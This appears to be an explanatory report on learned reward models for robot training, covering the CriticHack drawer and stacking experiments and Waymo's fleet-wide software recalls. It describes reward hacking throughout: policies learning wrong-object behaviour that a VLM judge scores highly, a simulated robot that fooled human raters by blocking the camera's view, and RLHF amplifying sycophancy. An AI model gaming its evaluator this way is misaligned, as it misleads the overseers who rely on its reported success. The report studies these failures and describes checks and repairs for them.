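Robometer also did better at detecting failures in 100 recordings of seven tasks. Performance was measured by F1 score, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. Robometer averaged 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini, but it scored only 0.58 on folding a towel. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't sense contact forces or how firmly a robot is gripping an object, so it may miss a bad grasp until the object falls.

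### Asking a general model which attempt is better

Developers can also get synthetic preferences from a general-purpose VLM without training it on robot videos. RL-VLM-F shows a VLM the final image of each of two attempts, asks which is closer to the goal, and trains a reward model on the answers. Liang and colleagues tested the comparison step using GPT-5 mini, which picked the better of two attempts at the same task 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for Robometer. Robometer had an advantage because it was given whole videos, and a final image can't show that the robot knocked over a glass on the way.

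The method by Luu and colleagues, described earlier, trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. For each recording, it computes

S = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action aₜ in situation sₜ, and α sets the scale. If the VLM prefers recording 1 to recording 2, training increases

log [e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(λS₂))]

where λ controls the influence of the rejected recording. This makes the policy more likely to repeat the actions in the preferred recording relative to those in the other. On the four simulated tasks where policies trained this way averaged 70 per cent, RL-VLM-F averaged 62 per cent.

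The formula treats a wrong preference the same as a right one, so if the VLM always ranks an arm hovering over a towel above one slowly lowering a toy, the policy will learn to hover.

### Too few failures to learn from

Laboratories usually collect demonstrations for policies to imitate, and they discard the bad ones. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this has made reward models over-optimistic. A model trained mostly on successes can learn that a hand near a lid usually means the task is going well, because it has seen few cases in which the hand reached the lid and something then went wrong.

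Three reward models were tested on RoboArena recordings to see how often they ranked two attempts in the same order as a human evaluator. The models were a small network trained on Open X-Embodiment, GPT-5 with a suitable prompt, and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM trained to estimate progress. They agreed with the human ranking on 72 to 77 per cent of pairs for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent for using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

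These figures show that the models judge difficult tasks poorly, but not that they are too generous, since a model that gave every attempt an extra point would still rank them all correctly. The evidence for over-optimism comes mainly from individual videos. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. In another, two of the models kept raising their scores while a robot spilled nuts beside a plate.

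Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GPT-5's prompt. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Videos of real failures improved the rankings by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of a failure improved them by about 10 per cent on pouring and tool use. These results support the view that missing examples cause at least some of the errors, and suggest that developers can reduce those errors without retraining the model.

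One objection is that cameras are the real limitation, because they don't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues reply that people can judge these attempts without such information. This is convincing for the spilled nuts, which anyone can see, but not for the refrigerator door left slightly ajar, which may look shut to people as well.

Another proposal is to have reward models report their uncertainty so that a person could check the doubtful cases. Tian and colleagues point out that developers can't estimate a false-positive rate from successes alone. A model may also be confident when it scores a kind of failure it has never seen, and then no person would check that attempt.

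### When the wording changes the score

A reward model should give the same attempt the same score whether the instruction is "put the cup in the sink" or "place the cup into the sink". Jeung, Yoon and colleagues tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), using 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine for each recording. The paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure, or switched between describing an action and describing its goal.

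Rewording alone could change a model's judgment from failure to success. This problem was common in both proprietary and open VLMs, and it worsened as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were not reliably better. Dedicated reward models trained on robot recordings were substantially more stable, which is a good reason to prefer them to general-purpose VLMs.

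An error that depends on wording can easily affect a whole fleet, because a company would normally write an instruction once and send it to every robot. If that wording makes the reward model's scores too high, all the robots will practise with the same inflated scores. This kind of error is easy to look for, because when two paraphrases produce different scores for the same video, at least one score must be wrong. A developer can therefore find suspicious cases without asking a person to label every attempt.

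### Shared ancestry

If a reward model has a blind spot, replacing it may help, but how much depends partly on how closely the new model is related to the old one.

RoboReward 4B and Robometer both started from the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, so they began with the same image processing. Lee and colleagues left the part that processes images unchanged when they trained RoboReward. If that part discards the small visual difference between a closed door and one slightly ajar, the rest of RoboReward can't recover it.

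Their training data overlap as well. About 42 per cent of Robometer's recordings come from Open X-Embodiment, and both models also learned from RoboArena. Liang and colleagues also included RoboReward's 45,072 training examples, converting the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. An error that GPT-5 mini made in checking the labels on those examples could therefore have reached both models. For another part of the dataset, the team used Qwen3-VL 4B, Robometer's base model, to remove recordings that seemed to have wrong labels.

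Related models can still make different mistakes. Robometer was better than RoboReward at telling whether a robot was performing the requested task, probably partly because its training included many pairs of different tasks. Switching to Robometer could therefore reduce wrong-object failures, though in later experiments it did not eliminate them.

Robometer and RoboReward 4B seem to do well and badly on the same tasks. Across the seven tasks in Liang and colleagues' failure-detection test, their scores have a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.32 for RoboReward 4B and GPT-5 mini. Seven tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and some tasks may be harder for any reasonably good model.

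Unrelated models can share a weakness too. On the recordings of two arms handling a towel, all 22 models in RoboRewardBench had an average error of at least one mark, whichever company made them. The videos may be hard to judge, or some of the labels may be wrong. Either way, switching to another of these models would not have solved the problem.

More developers may choose the same few reward models because they are convenient. The AI company Hugging Face offers Robometer as a ready-made component in LeRobot, its open robotics library, so a small team can add it with a few lines of code. A team that later wants to replace Robometer should first test the new model on the attempts that Robometer scored wrongly, because a model with a better average score could still make the same errors.

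## How training turns a scoring error into robot behaviour: the CriticHack experiments

A scoring error on a benchmark affects a robot only if training passes it on to the policy. In CriticHack, released in October 2026, Luo and colleagues tested whether that happens. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's scores as the reward, and then checked which drawer it had opened. Training made the robot open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often.

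### Training a robot to open the middle drawer

The upper drawer of the simulated cabinet was partly open at the start. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If the middle drawer did not reach 54 mm and the robot pulled the upper one more than 20 mm further out, the attempt was a wrong-object failure. All remaining attempts counted as other failures, and in most of them the robot made little progress. The categories were based on the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which Robometer could not access.

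The policy was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a movement. It had learned from demonstrations and never trained on a learned reward. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight video frames and the instruction, and this estimate became the reward. For comparison, Luo and colleagues repeated the training with a true reward, the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. They tested every policy from the same 512 starting conditions.

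Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with its developers' own training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's true completion signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

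The last figure has a margin of error of 3.6 points, so training on the true signal may not have changed wrong-object failures. The starting policy, scene and training method were the same in each case, which leaves the reward as the cause. All five Robometer runs increased wrong-object failures by between 9.2 and 13.5 points, while none of the five runs on the true signal increased them by more than 4.1. Two sets of five runs would separate this completely by chance less than once in 100 times.

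This weakness in Robometer was surprising because its developers had criticised RoboReward for the same error. When Liang and colleagues trained a physical arm with each model, success rose from 20 to 55 per cent with RoboReward and to 85 per cent with Robometer. CriticHack may have produced a different result because its drawers look alike and differ mainly in position. Luo and colleagues note that VLMs have known difficulties with spatial descriptions.

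On this task, the developers' recipe could also penalise a robot less for pulling the wrong drawer than for pulling the right one. It applies a penalty at every step and ends the attempt once Robometer's success estimate passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, that threshold would have ended 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes. It would also have ended the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes.

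Luo and colleagues also trained a second policy on a different drawer layout and compared its attempts before and after training from identical starting conditions. Over five Robometer runs, 302 failures that had not involved the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly taught the robot to pull a drawer instead of achieving nothing, and it had rewarded pulling either drawer.

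### The same behaviour on a physical arm

The researchers then ran the policies, without further training, on a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm, in front of a real cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the two rows for trained policies each combine results from three separately trained policies.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
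|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% | 80.8% |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% | 58.3% |
| Trained on the true completion signal | 20.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% |

The three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer 9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials each, and the other three did so 3, 5 and 4 times. The difference in wrong-object failures is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25, so its exact size is uncertain but its direction is fairly secure. The difference in success rates is small enough to be due to chance.

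Because all the training took place in simulation, these trials show that the bad habit carries over to hardware, but not what training on real video would do. Robometer's scores for the real videos suggest that it would produce the same habit. On the untrained policy's trials, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, successes 0.34 and all trials together 0.10. With only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes, it is less certain which of those two groups scores higher than that both score well above the overall average.

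### Why the usual checks pass

Before training, a developer would normally check that the reward model can distinguish successes from failures. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

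On the untrained policy's 512 attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But Luo and colleagues also calculated it separately for each kind of failure. Robometer scored 0.914 at telling successes from other failures and only 0.539 at telling them from wrong-object failures, which is close to guessing. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, or 17 per cent, so

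0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Many easy cases can hide complete failure on the hard ones. The overall figure would still have been about 0.76 even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success.

To test what Robometer's scores depended on, the researchers kept the same videos and changed the instruction. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell to 0.02 or less, so the model uses the instruction to some extent. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer could evidently match the instruction to the kind of task but not to the right drawer. RoboReward 8B had the same problem. When the instruction named the top drawer, it gave 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

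After training, a developer checking the robot's success rate would see that it had risen from about 17 to 27 per cent, with fewer failures overall. The developer would notice the problem only by sorting the remaining failures by type, which would show that wrong-object failures had risen from 14 to 25 per cent of all attempts.

### Which outcomes training makes more common

A short derivation explains why both outcomes grew. If training only maximises the score, the best policy is one that always produces the highest-scoring attempt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this collapse in language models. Developers often prevent it by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, so that training maximises

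J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here r is the score of an attempt and E_π is the average over the new policy's attempts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] over those attempts, where π(τ) is the probability that the new policy produces attempt τ. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β strengthens the penalty and so weakens the optimisation.

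Now define a policy π* by

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(τ) and substituting it into J gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so J is largest when π equals π*. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each attempt its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof for AI agents.

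In the drawer task, for example, Robometer's average score before training was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. The table uses β = 1 and assumes that every attempt receives the average score for its type.

| Outcome | Share before | Score | e^score | Share × e^score | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 0.326 | about 23% |
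| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.259 | about 18% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.823 | about 58% |

The products add up to 1.408, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both rise, and the share of other failures falls.

When optimisation is weak, e^(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. If p is the share of an outcome, m its mean score and M the mean score of all attempts, the share then changes by about

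p(m − M)/β

An outcome becomes more common if its mean score is above the average of the attempts it competes with. A wrong-object failure, which scores 0.61 against an average of 0.32, can therefore become more common even if successes score higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than correct ones on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts tested. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

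The condition also suggests that the problem should shrink as other failures become rare. With the drawer scores above, wrong-object failures score above the average only while other failures are more than about 7 per cent as common as successes. Further training could therefore eliminate wrong-object failures in a policy that already succeeds nine times in ten and rarely fails in other ways. It would not do so if wrong-object failures scored higher than successes, as they did for the second drawer policy, because they would then always be above the average.

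The formula describes an ideal optimum, whereas the drawer training limited how far each update could move the policy. To compare the two, Luo and colleagues chose β so that the predicted rise in Robometer's score matched the rise during training. The formula gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases, averaged over eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, but training can also produce new ones. Because the researchers needed the training result to choose β, the formula can forecast the direction of a change but not its size.

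### When true success starts to fall

Researchers usually recognise over-optimisation by a decline in true performance. An early example of a policy that fooled its judge came from robotics. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while people compared video clips of its attempts. It learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

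Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline in language models. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimised against the smaller ones. The true score, meaning the large model's score, first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed the curve

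R = ad − bd²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = a/2b and is back where it started at twice that distance. In their reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early, with no measurable improvement in the true score at a given distance.

More training data for the reward model raises the limit on achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit by about 41 per cent. The comparisons in the paper's experiments came from the true score, with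 random noise at most, so the result is no assurance that extra data would help if the labels kept confusing two drawers.

CriticHack links this familiar decline to a less visible problem, in which success keeps rising. The next table applies the reweighting formula to both drawer policies, again assuming that all outcomes of the same type get the same score. For the second policy, Robometer's average score was 0.63 for successes and 0.70 for wrong-object failures.

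| Strength of optimisation | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| β = 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| β = 0.02 | 85% | 15% | 4% | 96% |

The two policies look alike under gentle optimisation, but under strong optimisation the highest-scoring outcome becomes the most common, and for the second policy that is the wrong drawer. A developer who stopped at β = 0.1 would see success rise from 23 to 40 per cent and might reasonably decide to train further. Real scores vary within each type, so the highest scores matter more than the averages under strong optimisation.

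Luo and colleagues observed such a takeover in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that the policy turned into movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 attempts and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, while Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports an even more obvious case, in which the predicted reward rose during training but none of five runs solved the task. A simulated robot had to place a nut on a peg, and a general-purpose VLM judged at every time step whether it had finished. On clips from demonstrations, the VLM marked the task as complete in 5.3 per cent of those where it was unfinished and in only 0.6 per cent of those where it was finished. The policy could therefore collect rewards without finishing. Anyone measuring true success would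 have noticed this at once, but would have been reassured by the same measurement in the drawer experiment.

### Predictions made before training

Predicting new results is a stronger test of an explanation than fitting known ones, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second simulated task before training on it. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations in which half the stacks used the decoy, and it tended to choose a cube by its position.

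As a result, a stack with the wrong cube mainly replaces a stack with the right one, because a policy that reaches for one position more often reaches for the other less often. The relevant comparison is therefore between the scores of those two outcomes. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there.

| Layout | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
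|---|---|---|---|
| Target in first position, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in second position, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in first position, near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the layout with the increase, training on true success eliminated wrong-object stacks, so the task was learnable. In the other two layouts, training on Robometer's scores raised success to 88 and 84 per cent. The same reward model can therefore teach a robot the right task or the wrong one, depending on how the objects are arranged.

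These predictions depend on which attempts are compared. With the target in the second position, wrong-object stacks scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. Comparing them with that average would have wrongly predicted that training would reinforce them. Wrong-object stacks disappeared during training because correct stacks scored 0.73. To pick the right comparison, a developer has to understand how the policy chooses between actions, and could choose wrongly on a complicated task.

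In the third layout, the decoy was blue in some training scenes. Robometer distinguished blue from red much better than near-red from red, and the policy chose a single position for both kinds of scene. The clear scores from the blue scenes outweighed the misleading ones from the near-red scenes, so varying the training scenes cancelled out a scoring error, at least in this case.

### A check that needs only the untrained policy

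Developers can apply the same rule before training. They run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they are compared with, training will probably make them more common.

Luo and colleagues did this in nine studies, including two of the repair described below, and the check was right each time. They made seven of the nine predictions before training. RoboReward 8B's results show that a generally high score means little. It gave successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for all attempts was 0.79. The check correctly indicated an increase.

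It needs between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. A simulator labels the attempts automatically. On a physical robot, a person would have to watch the videos, which would take a little over four hours for 512 half-minute clips. That is practical for one robot task, but less so for a company with hundreds of tasks and frequent changes to its policies.

The developer also has to know which failures to look for, because the check only compares the scores of known types of failure.

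### Repairing the reward

If the check raises an alarm, gentler training only slows the problem. Wrong-object failures from the second drawer policy rose at every measurement, from an increase of 0.7 points after 10 rounds of training to 3.8 after 40. Subtracting Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for the correct instruction didn't work either, because it ranked wrong-object failures clearly above successes.

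Luo and colleagues instead changed the images. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's record of the scene and moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position. They then re-rendered the frames and scored them with the unchanged Robometer. If the robot had pulled out the upper drawer by mistake, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt no longer looked like progress. The average score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed almost the same, at 0.61.

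Training on these scores raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training on the true signal. In the stacking layout where Robometer had caused the increase, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials.

Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than 1 mm reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Almost every successful attempt had nudged another drawer slightly.

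The repair depends on a simulator, which can put a drawer back by restoring a saved state. A video of a real kitchen can't be changed that way, so fleets that learn from their own recordings, like those in the AgiBot projects, could not use the repair directly. It also needs an instruction that identifies the relevant objects, which "tidy the kitchen" does not. It would not help with a refrigerator door left ajar, because the robot has moved the correct object and the reward model misjudges the result.

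Developers who can label some attempts can also train a small program to recognise success. The researchers trained one on 384 labelled drawer attempts and used its output as the reward for the second drawer policy. The policy's success rate rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. Multiplying the program's score by Robometer's gave no detectable further benefit, so on this task most of the useful information came from the labels.

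*From Demonstrations to Rewards* proposes a way to reduce scoring errors without changing the model or the images. Its method, Demo2Reward, uses a second VLM to rewrite the instruction until the scoring model makes fewer mistakes on a few demonstrations. For a task in which a robot moved a can, this cut false positives on the demonstration clips from 26.1 per cent to zero, but the share of completed tasks that the model recognised also fell, from 100 to 68.8 per cent. On a physical robot that put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction led to about the same success rate as a reward based on the gripper's measured position. However, the clips of unfinished tasks are all early parts of successful demonstrations. None shows a robot confidently completing the wrong task, so the method might not have corrected the drawer error.

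### From one policy to many robots

CriticHack covers two tasks, one physical cabinet and policies that each learned a single job. The policies are small, with about 250 million trainable parameters, whereas many VLAs have billions. Larger policies might behave better, but size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs of different sizes to answer questions about images, using a crude automatic reward. A larger model judged that 42.6 per cent of the smallest VLM's answers exploited the reward, compared with 18.3 per cent for a VLM 16 times as large.

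No experiment has tested such a policy in a fleet, so its effects there can only be inferred. Suppose a company installed each policy from the physical trials on 1,000 robots in front of similar cabinets and asked each robot to open the middle drawer once. At the measured rates, about 83 robots would open the wrong drawer with the original policy, 100 after training on the true signal and 242 after training on Robometer's scores. Robometer training would also raise successes from 108 to 175, so the company's main performance figure would improve.

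Counting failures alone could understate how much the change matters. A robot that fumbles at a handle usually leaves the kitchen as it was, and someone can ask it to try again. Acting on the wrong object does change something, and in a pharmacy or a warehouse the result might be a wrong package that looks like a completed order.

Training separately might not protect a second company from the same failure if it used the same reward model. All eight Robometer runs and all three RoboReward runs on the first drawer policy increased wrong-object failures, despite random variation between runs. But these runs shared a starting policy and a scene, and the stacking results show how much the scene matters. Two companies whose robots trained in different kitchens could get opposite results from the same reward model, and a fleet that pooled recordings from both kitchens could get either result.

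## One driving system in thousands of cars: Waymo's recalls, 2023 to 2026

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen US cities and has recalled its fleet several times over faults in the driving software the cars share. Neither Waymo nor its regulators have publicly attributed any of these faults to a reward model, but the recalls are relevant to how one behaviour spreads through a fleet. In the drawer experiment, the step from one robot arm to 1,000 robots was an inference, whereas several Waymo cars with the same software have actually made the same mistake, sometimes on the same day.

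A US vehicle manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a Part 573 report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The manufacturer describes the defect, the events that revealed it and the remedy, so the reports are detailed but give only the manufacturer's account. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and some never do. Waymo owns its cars and sends them new software, so a recall doesn't have to take a car off the road.

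### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo says its software may have wrongly predicted where a vehicle towed in this way would go. The recall covered 444 cars.

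Waymo called such encounters exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but a car that meets a pickup in that position may still be very likely to hit it. Suppose a car meets such a pickup once every ten million miles and always hits it. The fleet would average only one minor collision per ten million miles, yet the next car to come up behind the same pickup would be certain to crash. A second human driver might have guessed the pickup's path differently, but the second Waymo car had the same prediction software as the first, and nothing had changed in the minutes between the two encounters.

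### School buses and the August 2025 release

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly but then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the path.

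The first known case occurred on 22 September. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), citing media reports. Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month, and the company installed corrected software in all the cars between 5 and 17 November, before deciding on a formal recall on 2 December. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) says the recall took 3,067 robotaxis off the road, but according to Waymo the cars only received an update.

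Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars had the defect, meaning that each had a copy of the software that would drive past a school bus in the right circumstances, whether or not that car had ever done so. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault, all from the 50 days between 25 September and 14 November. If all 3,067 cars were in service throughout, that is about one citation per 35 years of driving by a single car. Ordinary road testing of one car would almost certainly have missed the fault. Parking a school bus on a test track with its stop arm out might have revealed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought to test the new prediction method in that situation.

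Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were going to and from school. Waymo refused because it considered its software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

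More violations followed in January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate manufacturers, examined one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus before any other vehicle did. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers passed it as well.

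The new software may have worked as intended that morning, since the car stopped and asked for help. A fleet can show the same visible failure before and after a repair for two different reasons, and we can't tell them apart by counting violations. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also looking at similar incidents, including one on 14 January.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had completed the update. Waymo replied that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Both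 statements can be true if the violations took place mainly in the winter.

### Flood water and freeway work zones

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a speed limit of 40 mph. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The sensors evidently worked, and the error was in the car's response. After this one event, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars with its fifth and sixth generations of hardware and software. Both generations had the fault, but Waymo does not explain how much software they share.

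The faults on freeways affected several cars at a time. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane and into active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began as the car approached a merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 cars, all those then capable of driving on freeways without a person at the wheel. It was the company's sixth recall, by the count in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*

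These 13 entries happened on only three days. If each had fallen on a random day between 11 April and 18 May, independently of the others, seven or more would fall on the same day in about one in two million such periods. This assumes the same amount of freeway driving every day. The actual amount varied, but no realistic correction would make the grouping look like chance.

A badly marked closure can produce such a group without shared software, since it can mislead one human driver after another. The cars on 18 May had both a common trigger and common software, and both were probably necessary. The trigger alone would mislead only the drivers who happened to misread it. When every car has the same driving system, a closure that misleads the first car is likely to mislead others that arrive under similar conditions. A fuller test would compare how many Waymo cars entered each closure with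 how many passed it safely, and do the same for human drivers, but Waymo's report includes only the cars that entered.

### The November recalls and the California ban

Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, with software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight. In the autumn they entered closed lanes again. The recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones. No collisions resulted. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the subsequent recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

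California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV cited two incidents, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the DMV stressed that these incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May.

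The Burlingame entries were on 5 November, the day before Waymo's update, so they can't be used to judge whether it worked. The three entries on 9 November are the evidence that the update was not enough.

Waymo's other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that one car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished installing a fix on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

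### How far a wrong priority resembles a wrong reward

Waymo's work-zone report comes closest to describing a mistaken preference. Waymo attributes the fault to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. It mentions priorities in the general description and in its account of the seven Bay Area entries. For Phoenix, it says only that the cars did not recognise the closure signs and drove past them, so the priority explanation applies to some of the 13 entries at most.

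A simple model of driving decisions explains why these two causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Let p be the probability, according to the software, that a lane is closed. Let C be the cost that the software assigns to driving in a closed lane, and H the cost of staying close to some other hazard, such as a car cutting in. Software that minimises expected cost moves into the lane when

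pC < H

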